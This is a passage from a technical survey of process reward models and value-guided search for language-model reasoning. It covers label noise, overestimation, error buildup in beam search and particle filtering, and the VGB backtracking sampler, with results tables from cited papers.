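Mediocre candidates gain the most and good ones gain little. The labels still rank candidates correctly on average, but the gap between candidates with success rates of 0.3 and 0.9 shrinks from 0.60 to 0.06. A small prediction error can then rank the worse candidate first.

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that positive labels are least reliable when few completions succeeded. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand, one success in 8 implies an expected rate of 20%, and 8 successes imply 90%. Both produce a hard label of 1, because one success is enough. *ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) applies the same rule to a search tree, where a step counts as correct if any path from it reaches the right answer.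 A larger tree will therefore have more steps labeled as correct.

Hard labels can still be useful for judging whether a step is correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* varied the number of successes required to label a step correct from 1 to 7 out of 8, and its PRMs got worse as the requirement rose.

### Right answers after wrong steps

A completer can reach the right answer after a wrong step, either by correcting the mistake or by luck. *ProcessBench* (2024) contains 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The last two benchmarks have harder competition problems.

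A value model should count completions that recover from a wrong step and reach the correct answer. For a process reward model (PRM) that judges individual steps, however, a positive label on a wrong step is a false positive. A correct step gets a negative label, which is a false negative, when the completer fails later in the solution. If the completer solves a hard problem only 5% of the time, all 8 completions from a correct step will fail 66% of the time.

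Ding and colleagues compared Monte Carlo labels from four completers with the human labels in ProcessBench. On problems the completer rarely solved, the Monte Carlo labels often placed the first error too early and so underestimated correct steps. They placed it too late when the completer could repair the mistake, which overestimated incorrect steps. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a capable completer, this overestimation occurred mostly on problems it usually solved.

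Sampling more completions can add false positives, because a hard label is positive if any completion reaches the right answer. If a completer recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, the step gets a positive hard label 19% of the time with 4 completions and 96% of the time with 64. Wang and colleagues saw this effect on 160 steps from GSM8K that they labeled by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were 86% accurate with 4 completions and less accurate with more. Soft labels, which give the fraction of completions that reach the right answer, got closer to the human labels as completions increased.

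Agreement with human labels was much lower on the harder problems of PRM800K, the dataset of Lightman and colleagues. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven completers with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and their hard labels matched the human labels on 61–66.5% of steps. The largest completers did no better than the small ones specialized in mathematics. Xie and colleagues then used a language model to find successful completions that explicitly corrected the step being labeled, and counted these as failures. Agreement rose to 67–71%, so self-correction explains some of the disagreement but leaves most of it unexplained.

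False negatives are also common in practice. Zhang and colleagues labeled the same 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo estimation and with a language-model judge, then trained a PRM on each set of labels. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels accepted only 41.3% of fully correct solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels accepted 97.1%.

Value functions for formal theorem proving have a related problem. The training data usually contain a known proof, and researchers often label every other step that the policy proposes as a negative example, because it is hard to check whether that step could lead to a different proof. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *CARTS* that some of these negatives are false. For example, the commands `intro h` and `intro H` do the same thing in the proof language Lean, but the known proof may contain only one of them. These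 false negatives lower the predicted values of good alternatives. Negative examples can also far outnumber positive ones, which pushes predictions down further.

### A different model finishes the solution

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a PRM's error into two parts. Let $r$ be the prediction for a partial solution, $q_1$ the completer's true chance of success and $q_2$ that of the model being guided. Then

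$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2).$$

The first part comes from limited data and imperfect training. The second part remains even if the PRM predicts the completer's success perfectly. This second part is positive when the completer is more likely to succeed than the guided model, and negative when the completer is less likely to.

In the bakery problem, suppose a strong completer succeeds 98% of the time after the correct step "27 rolls left" and 50% of the time after the mistake "117 rolls", because it often corrects the mistake. The weaker model being guided succeeds 90% and 10% of the time. Value estimates that perfectly predict the completer's success rate are then too high for the guided model by 0.08 after the correct step and by 0.40 after the mistake. The correct step still ranks first, but its lead falls from 0.80 to 0.48. A strong completer can therefore inflate the estimates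 of bad steps more than those of good ones.

Qiao and colleagues measured both parts of the error on mathematics problems with images. When the completer and the guided model were the same, errors on familiar types of problem centered on zero, but errors on Geometry3K, a dataset held out of training, were much larger. When a weaker 2-billion-parameter model finished the solutions instead, the predictions were too high on average. The overestimation was worse on MathVision, another unfamiliar dataset, but the first part of the error probably contributed there as well.

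*Rewarding Progress* (2024) notes that a weak completer's chance of success is close to zero from most states. The completer's labels therefore hardly distinguish good steps from bad ones.

### Predicted and actual success

An early step often reveals little about how a solution will end. Nearly every solution to the bakery problem begins with 6 × 12 = 72, so from that step a value model can at best predict the average success rate of solutions that begin this way. If the model also cannot detect how hard the problem is for the policy, it will predict something close to the average for its training data, which is too high for hard problems and too low for easy ones. PRMs tend to be less reliable far from the answer, but an error caused by the problem's difficulty affects all candidates about equally and leaves their order unchanged.

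In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured overestimation directly. They sampled solutions from six language models and had the same model finish each partial solution many times. They compared the success rate of these completions with the score that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM that Zhang and colleagues had released, gave the partial solution. The table shows three of the models on MATH-500 and on AIME, a much harder competition. The gap is the average difference between score and success rate, after grouping partial solutions with similar scores.

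| Model writing the solutions | Gap, MATH-500 | Squared error due to overestimates | Gap, AIME | Squared error due to overestimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.28 | 92% | 0.24 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.10 | 84% | 0.35 | 97% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.11 | 71% | 0.51 | 97% |

Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worse for weaker models and harder problems. The claim about weaker models holds on MATH-500 but not on AIME, where overestimation was largest for two models trained to write long chains of reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen solved 14% of the AIME problems on its first attempt, while Llama 3.2 1B solved 0.4%. Llama's poor solutions may have been easier for the PRM to score correctly, and the long reasoning texts may have been less like the PRM's training data.

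These partial solutions came from ordinary sampling, so the overestimation was present before any search had favored high scores.

Training labels that are mostly positive can contribute to overestimation. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout, because a wrong solution usually contains several correct steps before its first error. Suppose a process reward model (PRM) is well calibrated on this mixture, and then rates steps for a harder problem, where only 30% are correct. If nothing else differs, Bayes' rule implies that steps with a score of 0.80 are correct only 39% of the time.

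Despite these overestimates, the PRM that Park and colleagues tested was useful for ranking. With Llama 3.2 1B on MATH-500, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 solutions raised accuracy from 22.6% to 47.6%. The overestimates caused problems when Park and colleagues used the same scores to decide how many solutions to generate. The inflated scores made nearly every problem look easy, so the program stopped after about one solution, and accuracy was only 22.8%.

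### Wrong steps with high scores

Most evaluations of PRMs measure how well they detect errors, which is different from measuring overestimation. PRMBench, for example, contains correct and incorrect steps for a PRM to classify. Agrawal and colleagues compare published results:

| Scorer | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
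| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |

The first two accept more than two-thirds of wrong steps. GenPRM-7B errs more often by rejecting correct steps, so a bias toward acceptance is common but not universal. Agrawal and colleagues argue that false positives do more damage, because a search can continue from a wrong step, whereas a false negative may only mean another attempt. That holds if other good candidates remain, but in beam search a false negative can remove the last usable one.

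These percentages depend on the score threshold for accepting a step. If a scorer gave wrong steps 0.7 and correct ones 0.9, it would accept every wrong step at a threshold of 0.5 but still rank every correct step above every wrong one.

A PRM that detects errors better does not necessarily select better solutions. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on three kinds of label and tested them in two ways. One was ProcessBench, whose score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy at finding the first wrong step and the accuracy at recognizing fully correct solutions. The other was best-of-8 accuracy, averaged over seven sets of problems.

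| Training labels | Solutions | ProcessBench score | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The order is reversed, although the differences in best-of-8 accuracy are small. A simple majority vote beat all three, with 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain that best-of-8 counts a solution as correct if its answer is right, even if the reasoning is wrong, so a PRM can lose accuracy by correctly rejecting a flawed solution. On flawed solutions with right answers, PRMs from other groups found the wrong step in at most 28% of cases on average, while the models Zhang and colleagues released found it in 54% and 58%.

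### How search finds unfamiliar text

A large set of candidates is more likely to include rare steps, and partial solutions also become less typical with each round of selection. Ordinary sampling produces a step that scores in the top sixteenth of the policy's steps about one time in 16, but if the ranks of successive steps were independent, it would produce five in a row only about once in a million attempts. A training set of ordinary solutions would therefore contain almost no such paths, but a search that keeps the best of 16 candidates at each step produces them routinely.

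Selecting convincing wrong solutions for PRM800K partly addresses this, because the selection process searches for overestimated text. But the labelers saw whole solutions from one model, and a PRM trained on them may be less reliable on another model's writing. Wang and colleagues suggest this mismatch as one reason their automatic labels gave better results than PRM800K when choosing among Llama models' solutions on MATH. Their dataset was also four times as large, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mismatch.

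## How do errors build up from one reasoning step to the next?

Beam search cannot recover a partial solution it has dropped. It can therefore reach a correct answer only if every selection keeps at least one partial solution that the policy could still complete correctly. Let $s$ be the chance that a selection keeps such a partial solution, given that one has survived until then. If $s$ is the same each time, the chance that one survives all $L$ selections is $s^L$.

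| Chance per selection | After 5 selections | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

If a scorer fails at one selection in 20, a search with 20 selections will lose every usable path almost two-thirds of the time. To have a 90% chance of making 100 selections without a failure, the scorer can fail only about once in 1,000 selections.

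Long solutions are even harder without a scorer. If the policy writes a correct step 80% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, a 50-step solution is correct about once in 70,000 attempts. If each step has enough candidates to include a correct one, and a scorer keeps a usable path 95% of the time at each step, a search succeeds about 8% of the time. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated a policy with the same 80% success rate per step. As solutions got longer, best-of-N and majority voting quickly lost accuracy, while beam search stayed much more accurate.

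### Shared errors and spare paths

The table assumes that every problem has the same failure rate. Suppose instead that the scorer never fails on half of the problems and fails at 10% of selections on the other half. Its average failure rate at the first selection is still 5%, but a usable path survives 20 selections in 56% of searches rather than 36%. On the harder half, a usable path survives in only 12% of searches.

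Keeping several usable paths also helps, but only if the scorer doesn't misjudge them all at once. Suppose that each selection starts with four usable partial solutions in the beam, and the scorer drops each one with probability 0.3. If the errors are independent, it drops all four 0.8% of the time, and at least one usable path survives 20 selections 85% of the time. If the errors are identical, it drops all four 30% of the time, and the chance that any survive 20 selections is below 0.1%.

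Beam search tends to make errors more alike because the candidates it keeps can all descend from one partial solution. Suppose a program extends each of 4 partial solutions in four ways and keeps the 4 highest-scoring results out of 16. If the scorer overrates a partial solution that contains a confidently worded mistake, its four continuations probably get high scores too, since they contain the same mistake, and they can take all four places. Every remaining candidate then contains the mistake, so it's too late for the program to switch to another one if the scorer scores the mistake low one step later.

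Particle filtering, also known as sequential Monte Carlo, replaces the strict cut with random selection. The program keeps N partial solutions, called particles, and at each step draws N survivors with replacement, giving higher-scoring ones a better chance. Good candidates can still disappear by chance. Even if all scores are equal, four particles will all descend from a single ancestor after about six rounds on average. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reports that this resampling reduces the variety of the final texts, measured by the number of different four-word sequences. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes early commitment to a few paths to overconfident process reward models, and finds more overconfidence in the weaker of two models.

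He and colleagues prove that overestimated candidates can displace the correct path even when the scorer is the policy's own likelihood. Their program has no access to the policy's token probabilities, so it estimates them by drawing N samples after each partial solution. A token with a true probability of one in a million that appears once in 100 samples gets an estimate of 1%. Because there are so many rare tokens, some nearly always appear in the samples, and those are overestimated.

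Let the right token have probability $1/C$ at each step. He and colleagues construct a case in which ordinary beam search loses the right answer at least half the time unless N exceeds $C^2/16$. For a right token with a probability of 2%, this is 156 samples per partial solution. Ignoring tokens whose estimated probability is below a threshold reduces the required number from roughly $C^2$ to roughly $C$, for a fixed solution length. With this filter, the chance of losing the right path is at most

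$$L\,e^{-N/(2CL^2)} + \frac{2C}{b}\,e^{-\kappa^2 N/(48C)}.$$

The first term covers the chance that the right token falls below the threshold at one of the L steps, so it grows with length. The second covers the chance that competing paths fill all b places in the beam, so a wider beam reduces it. The constant $\kappa$ is the smallest margin, in average log-probability per token, by which the right path exceeds any competing path of the same length. The result requires a positive margin at every length. Without one, a beam of width 1 can lose the right path at least 75% of the time, however many samples it draws.

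### Sampling in proportion to value

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how errors build up when a program samples each step with probabilities based on the learned values, instead of keeping the step with the highest value. The program is meant to draw complete solutions $y$ with probability proportional to $\pi(y)\,r(y)$, where $\pi(y)$ is the policy's probability of writing $y$ and $r(y)$ is the reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, this target is the policy's distribution restricted to correct solutions.

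With the exact value function $V$, the program can draw from the target one step at a time, choosing step $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{V(s \oplus a)}{V(s)}.$$

After "72 rolls" in the bakery problem, the three next steps contribute 0.63, 0.06 and 0.01 to the state's value of 0.70, so the program chooses them with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. It chooses later steps the same way, so every solution it finishes is correct, including the few that begin with "8 bags for all the rolls".

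This method preserves the variety of the policy's correct solutions, and sometimes it also earns more reward than beam search. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which beam search fails even with exact values. The policy picks 0 or 1 at random at each of 20 steps. If the first choice is 1, the reward is always 1/512. If the first choice is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten choices are all 0, and nothing otherwise. The average reward after a first choice of 0 is therefore 1/1,024, half of what it is after a 1. Beam search with up to 512 survivors drops every path that begins with 0 and earns 1/512. Sampling with the exact values begins with 0 a third of the time and then always earns the full reward. Beam search earns less because it ranks partial paths by their average reward rather than by the best reward they can reach.

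### Two small errors with large effects

Real programs have only an approximation $\hat V$ of the value function. Rohatgi and colleagues use two examples to show that step-by-step sampling can amplify the errors in $\hat V$.

In the first example, the policy writes H letters, each chosen at random from a, b and c, and a text is correct if it contains no c. The target is therefore to choose a and b equally often. The approximate value function correctly gives 0 to any text that contains a c. For other texts, it overestimates the value by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ when the latest letter is an a. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the error never exceeds 10%, however long the text is.

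The program now chooses the letter a with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/(2+\varepsilon)$, which is 52.4% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Over 400 letters, it writes 209.5 a's on average instead of 200. The count has a standard deviation of 10, so the shift is almost as large as the ordinary variation between texts. Texts with at least 205 a's make up 33% of the target distribution but 69% of the program's output.

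The difference between these two percentages, 0.37, is the total variation distance. It is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it grows with length as follows:

| Number of letters H | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
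| 1 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 0.37 |
| 1,600 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 |

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance is at least a constant times $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ until it nears its maximum. The distance increases with $H$ because the number of extra a's grows in proportion to $H$, while random variation in that number grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{H}$. For 400 letters, $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ is 2, so the unstated constant matters, and the direct calculation above is more informative.

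Every text the program writes is still correct because it never chooses a c, so a user who wants one correct answer is unaffected. But the program distorts the distribution of texts, which matters if the user wants varied solutions or a fair sample of test cases.

In the second example, the error does reduce the reward. The policy writes 0 or 1 at random, and the reward is the share of 1s. The target balances this reward against a penalty for departing from the policy, and the best balance is to write 1 about 73% of the time. The approximate value function gives each partial text the true value of the text before its latest digit. Its estimates are always within a factor of 2 of the truth, but texts that differ only in their last digit get equal scores. The program therefore writes 1 only half the time.

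A scorer for mathematics could be late in this way if it detected a mistake only when a later step made the consequences clear. Rohatgi and colleagues produced such a delay in a value function trained on an artificial task. At certain positions, the network had to learn whether the sum of several earlier digits was even, which is known to be hard for neural networks. One position later, the answer was visible in the text. The network learned these easy positions well before the hard ones.

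### Value functions that are exact for another reward

Errors build up in step-by-step sampling when the value function disagrees with itself from one step to the next. Let $A(s)$ be the average of $\hat V$ over the possible next steps, weighted by how often the policy writes them. The program chooses step $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)\,\hat V(s \oplus a)/A(s)$. Multiplying these probabilities along a path $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_H$ gives the probability of a complete solution $y$:

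$$\pi(y)\,\frac{\hat V(s_H)}{A(s_0)} \prod_{h=1}^{H-1} \frac{\hat V(s_h)}{A(s_h)}.$$

A value function is consistent if $\hat V(s) = A(s)$ for every unfinished solution. Every factor in the product is then 1, so the probability of a solution depends only on the policy and the final score. The value function in the letters example is inconsistent. The factor is 1.10/1.05 after an a and 1/1.05 after a b, so each additional letter distorts the distribution further.

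A consistent value function is the exact value function for some reward, namely the scores it gives to complete solutions. If those scores are wrong, the program samples from the wrong distribution, but the error does not grow with the number of steps, H. For estimates within a factor $\kappa$ of the truth, Rohatgi and colleagues bound the total variation distance by $\sqrt{2\log\kappa}$ if the value function is consistent, and by H times as much if it isn't. With errors of up to 10% ($\kappa = 1.1$), the bound for a consistent value function is 0.44 at any length. This bound is loose, because the distance can be at most $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$, which is less than 0.05.

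Even when a value model is trained to predict outcomes, its value for a partial solution may not equal the average of its values after each possible next step, because its errors before and after the step can differ. Another mismatch arises if the training labels come from solutions completed by a model other than the policy being guided. Values that are exact for that model average correctly over its own next steps, but generally not over the policy's.

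One way to ensure consistency is to train a second policy $\tilde\pi$ and define the value through the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. Each step multiplies the value by $\tilde\pi(a \mid s)/\pi(a \mid s)$, and the average of this ratio under $\pi$ is always 1. Rohatgi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which these implicit value functions guided individual tokens better than directly trained value functions. However, a perfectly consistent value function could still be exact for the wrong reward, such as one that favors confident writing.

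### A random walk that can step back

The remedy that Rohatgi and colleagues propose for ordinary value functions is VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It generalizes a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. VGB moves through the tree of partial solutions, and each move can add a step or delete the latest one. In state $s$, the possible moves have these weights:

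- going back by deleting the latest step has weight $\hat V(s)$;
- adding step $a$ has weight $\pi(a \mid s)\,\hat V(s \oplus a)$.

The program stays where it is half the time, which ensures that the walk settles into a stable distribution. Otherwise, it picks a move with probability proportional to the move's weight. It can only move forward from the root and only move back from a complete solution.

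If the value function is consistent, the forward weights add up to the backward weight, so when the walk moves, it goes back half the time. It goes back more often if the next steps score worse on average than the current state. Suppose the scorer in the bakery problem is one step late and gives "117 rolls" a score of 0.70, the value of "72 rolls". The next steps finish the solution and receive their true rewards, which average 0.10, so VGB goes back with probability 0.70/(0.70 + 0.10), or 88%. From "27 rolls left", where the next steps average 0.90, it goes back only 44% of the time.

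In the long run, the walk visits complete solutions in the right proportions even if the intermediate values are wrong. Let $\pi(s)$ be the policy's probability of writing the partial solution $s$, and suppose the walk visits each state in proportion to $\pi(s)\,[\hat V(s) + A(s)]$. It then moves from $s$ to $s \oplus a$ with frequency proportional to $\pi(s \oplus a)\,\hat V(s \oplus a)$ and moves back equally often, so the proportions remain stable. A complete solution $y$ has no next step, so $A(y) = 0$ and the walk visits it in proportion to $\pi(y)\,\hat V(y)$. If the final score is the true reward, this is the target distribution. Errors in the intermediate values affect only how much time the walk spends on unfinished solutions and how long it takes to settle.

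The main guarantee applies when final rewards are exact and intermediate values are within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the truth. One run then takes on the order of $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ moves, ignoring logarithmic factors. A run may stop at an unfinished solution, but it stops at a complete one with probability at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon)H)$. Getting an answer therefore takes on the order of $H$ runs, or about $H^3$ moves in total. Making the walk stay longer at complete solutions can reduce this total to about $H^2$.

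Ignoring constants, H = 20 requires 400 moves per run and 8,000 per answer, and H = 400 requires 160,000 per run and 64 million per answer. Step-by-step sampling takes only H moves. The extra moves are practical when each one adds a whole reasoning step, but not when each adds a single token and the answer is thousands of tokens long.

Ordinary mathematics questions have no exact final rewards. Rohatgi and colleagues show that VGB still avoids building up errors along the path without them, but any errors in the final scores carry over into its output.

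The condition on the intermediate values is also stricter than it looks, because it concerns relative error. Suppose that only one sequence of 40 binary choices is correct and the policy chooses at random. After up to 20 choices, no partial solution has a value above about one in a million. A scorer that rates all of these partial solutions at 0 therefore has almost no absolute error, but it doesn't help with the first half of the solution. A value model trained to minimize squared error can easily have this fault on hard problems. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a guarantee that requires only a bound on the average relative error over solutions from the target distribution. This weaker guarantee ensures only that the program doesn't make most good solutions far too rare, and the bound on the number of moves rises to the order of $H^5$.

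VGB can repair an early mistake only by deleting everything after it. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends VGB to language models that fill in hidden tokens in any order, so the walk can hide and rewrite a token anywhere in the text. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB belongs to a broader class of random walks that can return to earlier states.

### Tests with brackets and code

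Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on small tasks. In the main one, a language model trained from scratch completed strings of 32 round and square brackets so that every bracket was matched. Its training data contained mostly square brackets, so a prompt of 16 round brackets was unfamiliar, and the model completed it correctly only 2.8% of the time. The researchers then trained value functions on 10,000 completions of that prompt. The table shows results for 3,000 new completions per method, with no exact check at the end.

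| Method | Average steps | Correct | Different correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Step-by-step sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 at each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32 at each token | 544 | 92.6% | 1 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Allowing backtracking raised accuracy from 58% to 93% but took 23 times as many steps. Choosing the best of 8 tokens was slightly more accurate and needed much less computation, but it found few distinct answers. A version with momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, removed most of the extra computation.

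In step-by-step sampling, the first mistake often came between the fourth and eighth of 17 tokens, and on average the scores fell soon afterward. Backtracking can therefore help well before the last token.

In a second test, VGB with an exact check at the end matched the target distribution more closely than step-by-step sampling on all 12 prompts. But with an exact check, one can also sample from the policy until a completion passes, which is simpler and gives exactly the right distribution. This simpler method took between 276 and 981 steps per correct answer, compared with 315 to 508 for VGB, and VGB took fewer steps on 10 of the 12 prompts. The momentum version had no clear advantage over step-by-step sampling in matching the distribution.

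In the code test, a language model with half a billion parameters wrote one-line tests for a Python function that appends an item to a list. VGB and step-by-step sampling both used an exact check at the end, so the comparison concerned only the distribution of correct tests. VGB came closer to the right distribution of list lengths, with an error of 70 compared with 92 for step-by-step sampling. The two methods were about equal in the types of items and the number of different tests.

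In a related comparison of accuracy on this task, VGB had an advantage when the value function used an average over all the tokens written so far, but not when it used only the model's internal representation of the latest token.

Another task shows why a program may need to go back even if its scorer is always right about the text so far. The same language model had to write a sentence without the letter "e", and the scorer only checked whether the text so far contained an "e". Step-by-step sampling produced the word "hamburgars", presumably because the model had begun a word that it could not finish correctly without an "e". A language-model judge rated VGB's sentences as more coherent.

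These experiments support the claim that going back can correct a flawed value function, but the outputs were at most 50 tokens long and none of the tasks involved mathematical reasoning.

### How accurate must a scorer be for long solutions?

In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026), Zhu and Lu relate how accurate a scorer must be to the number of steps, T. They measure a scorer's inconsistency by its Bellman error, the mismatch between a partial solution's score and the average score of its next steps. If this mismatch is at most on the order of $1/T$, the computation particle filtering needs grows as a power of T. They also prove that with larger mismatches, the computation can grow exponentially in the worst case, as it can without any guidance.

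The scale of $1/T$ matters because errors can multiply across steps. If final scores are exact and each earlier score is within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the average score at the next step, the first score can be wrong by a factor of up to $(1+\varepsilon)^T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this factor is 6.7 for 20 steps and almost 14,000 for 100. With $\varepsilon = 1/T$, it stays below 2.72 for any $T$. Mismatches of at most $1/T$ at every step therefore satisfy the condition for VGB's main guarantee, which requires all values to be within a constant factor of the truth.

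Values can stay fairly accurate even when the mismatch at each step is large. In the letters example, the mismatch is about 5% at every step, which is much larger than $1/T$ for long texts, but the values are never off by more than 10% because the mismatches don't accumulate. VGB can handle this scorer at any length. Scorers do the most damage when their mismatches all point in the same direction along a path.

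Zhu and Lu also prove that guidance along a single path cannot get arbitrarily close to the target distribution unless the scorer is perfect. The program needs some way to correct its choices, such as several particles, backtracking, or a final test that accepts or rejects a proposed solution.

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, give a more detailed bound for particle filtering. With N particles and H steps, the total variation distance from the target is at most

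$$\sqrt{\frac{H^2\,C_{\text{act}}\,(1 + C_{\chi^2})}{N}}.$$

Here $C_{\text{act}}$ is the largest ratio of any single step's probability under the target to its probability under the policy, and $C_{\chi^2}$ measures the scorer's error and is 0 for a perfect scorer. To keep the distance fixed, the number of particles must grow with the square of the number of steps. For 20 steps, a perfect scorer and $C_{\text{act}} = 2$, the bound requires 80,000 particles to guarantee a distance of 0.1. Programs can extend all the particles in parallel, so the running time grows only with H, whereas VGB makes its moves one after another.

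The number of particles needed unavoidably depends to some extent on the reasoning length $H$. With a perfect scorer, step-by-step sampling needs only one path, but Golowich and colleagues show that standard particle filtering still needs at least on the order of $\sqrt H$ particles in some cases. If the scorer is only correct to within a constant factor, any particle-filtering method that doesn't look ahead needs a number of particles that grows at least slightly with $H$.

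Golowich and colleagues then tested whether these quantities predict results with real language models. In an artificial task, a model given one prompt had to imitate its own output for another. The sampling error rose with $C_{\text{act}}$ and with the scorer's error, as the theory predicts. On MATH-500, particle filtering with 32 particles was more accurate than best-of-32 on most problems. But scorers closer to the true value function did not give higher accuracy, and larger errors often went with better results. The theory is about how well a program reproduces a whole distribution of correct solutions, whereas a mathematics benchmark requires only one correct answer.

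## How many candidates per step can a noisy scorer handle?

With more candidates at each step, a search is more likely to have a good one to choose, but the scorer also has more chances to overrate a bad one. Dalal and colleagues propose a formula for the number of candidates beyond which a larger search does harm. Their model covers a single selection among $n$ candidates. One candidate is correct and has true quality $\mu_c$. The other $n-1$ are wrong and share a lower true quality, $\mu_w$. The scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The quality gap is $\Delta = \mu_c - \mu_w$.

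The correct candidate's score is $\mu_c$ on average, because there is only one such candidate. The highest wrong score is the maximum of $n-1$ noisy scores, so on average it exceeds $\mu_w$ by approximately

$$B = \sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}.$$

In the earlier Atari analysis by some of the same researchers, unfamiliar actions gained part of their advantage from larger errors. Here all errors are the same size, and the wrong candidates have an advantage only because there are more of them. Their best score catches up with the correct candidate's average score when $B = \Delta$. Solving for $n$ gives the proposed limit:

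$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A beam of width $k$ produces $n = k^2$ candidates in their experiments, so the widest useful beam is $\hat k = \lfloor\sqrt{\hat n}\rfloor$. The last column below shows how often a scorer with the given ratio would score the correct candidate above a single wrong one.

| $\Delta/\sigma$ | Limit on candidates $\hat n$ | Limit on beam width $\hat k$ | Correct candidate beats one wrong candidate |
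|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 1 | 64% |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 | 92% |
| 2.33 | 16 | 4 | 95% |
| 3 | 91 | 9 | 98% |

The limit is very sensitive to the scorer. Increasing the ratio from 2.33 to 3 raises the limit from 16 candidates to 91. By this formula, a scorer that is right in three out of four pairwise comparisons supports a beam width of only 1, which is ordinary sampling rather than search.

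### Perplexity and a process reward model

Dalal and colleagues tested beam widths of 1 to 4 by having models answer questions from *MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark contains 5,975 pairs of questions and worked solutions, and was originally designed to test whether language models can find the errors in the solutions. Nearly all the questions are multiple-choice, on subjects such as biology, medicine and logic, so faulty reasoning can still end in the right answer.

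Three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters wrote the solutions. In one set of runs, the score was each model's own perplexity on the question and all the steps so far. The other set used only the latest step's score from the Math-Shepherd process reward model (PRM). The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten subjects and three runs, with standard errors.

| Model | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
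|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Perplexity | 71.3 ± 1.0 | 71.1 ± 1.0 | 71.2 ± 1.1 | 71.4 ± 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity | 59.7 ± 1.3 | 58.4 ± 1.5 | 58.5 ± 2.1 | 54.3 ± 3.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Perplexity | 42.4 ± 1.6 | 42.0 ± 1.7 | 41.0 ± 2.1 | 38.5 ± 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | PRM | 71.7 ± 1.2 | 73.8 ± 1.3 | 73.9 ± 1.4 | 75.1 ± 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PRM | 59.2 ± 1.7 | 63.4 ± 1.8 | 64.7 ± 1.8 | 65.4 ± 2.4 |
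| Mistral 7B | PRM | 42.3 ± 2.7 | 50.8 ± 3.3 | 47.9 ± 3.6 | 51.2 ± 3.7 |

With perplexity as the scorer, Qwen's accuracy stayed flat, while Llama's fell by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. With the PRM, accuracy at width 4 rose by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral. The PRM was trained on mathematics problems, but it helped on a benchmark that is mostly about other subjects.

The perplexity losses are uncertain. If the results at different widths were independent, Llama's loss would be about 1.5 times its standard error and Mistral's about 1.2 times. Comparing the widths subject by subject would probably be more precise, because the standard errors include differences between subjects.

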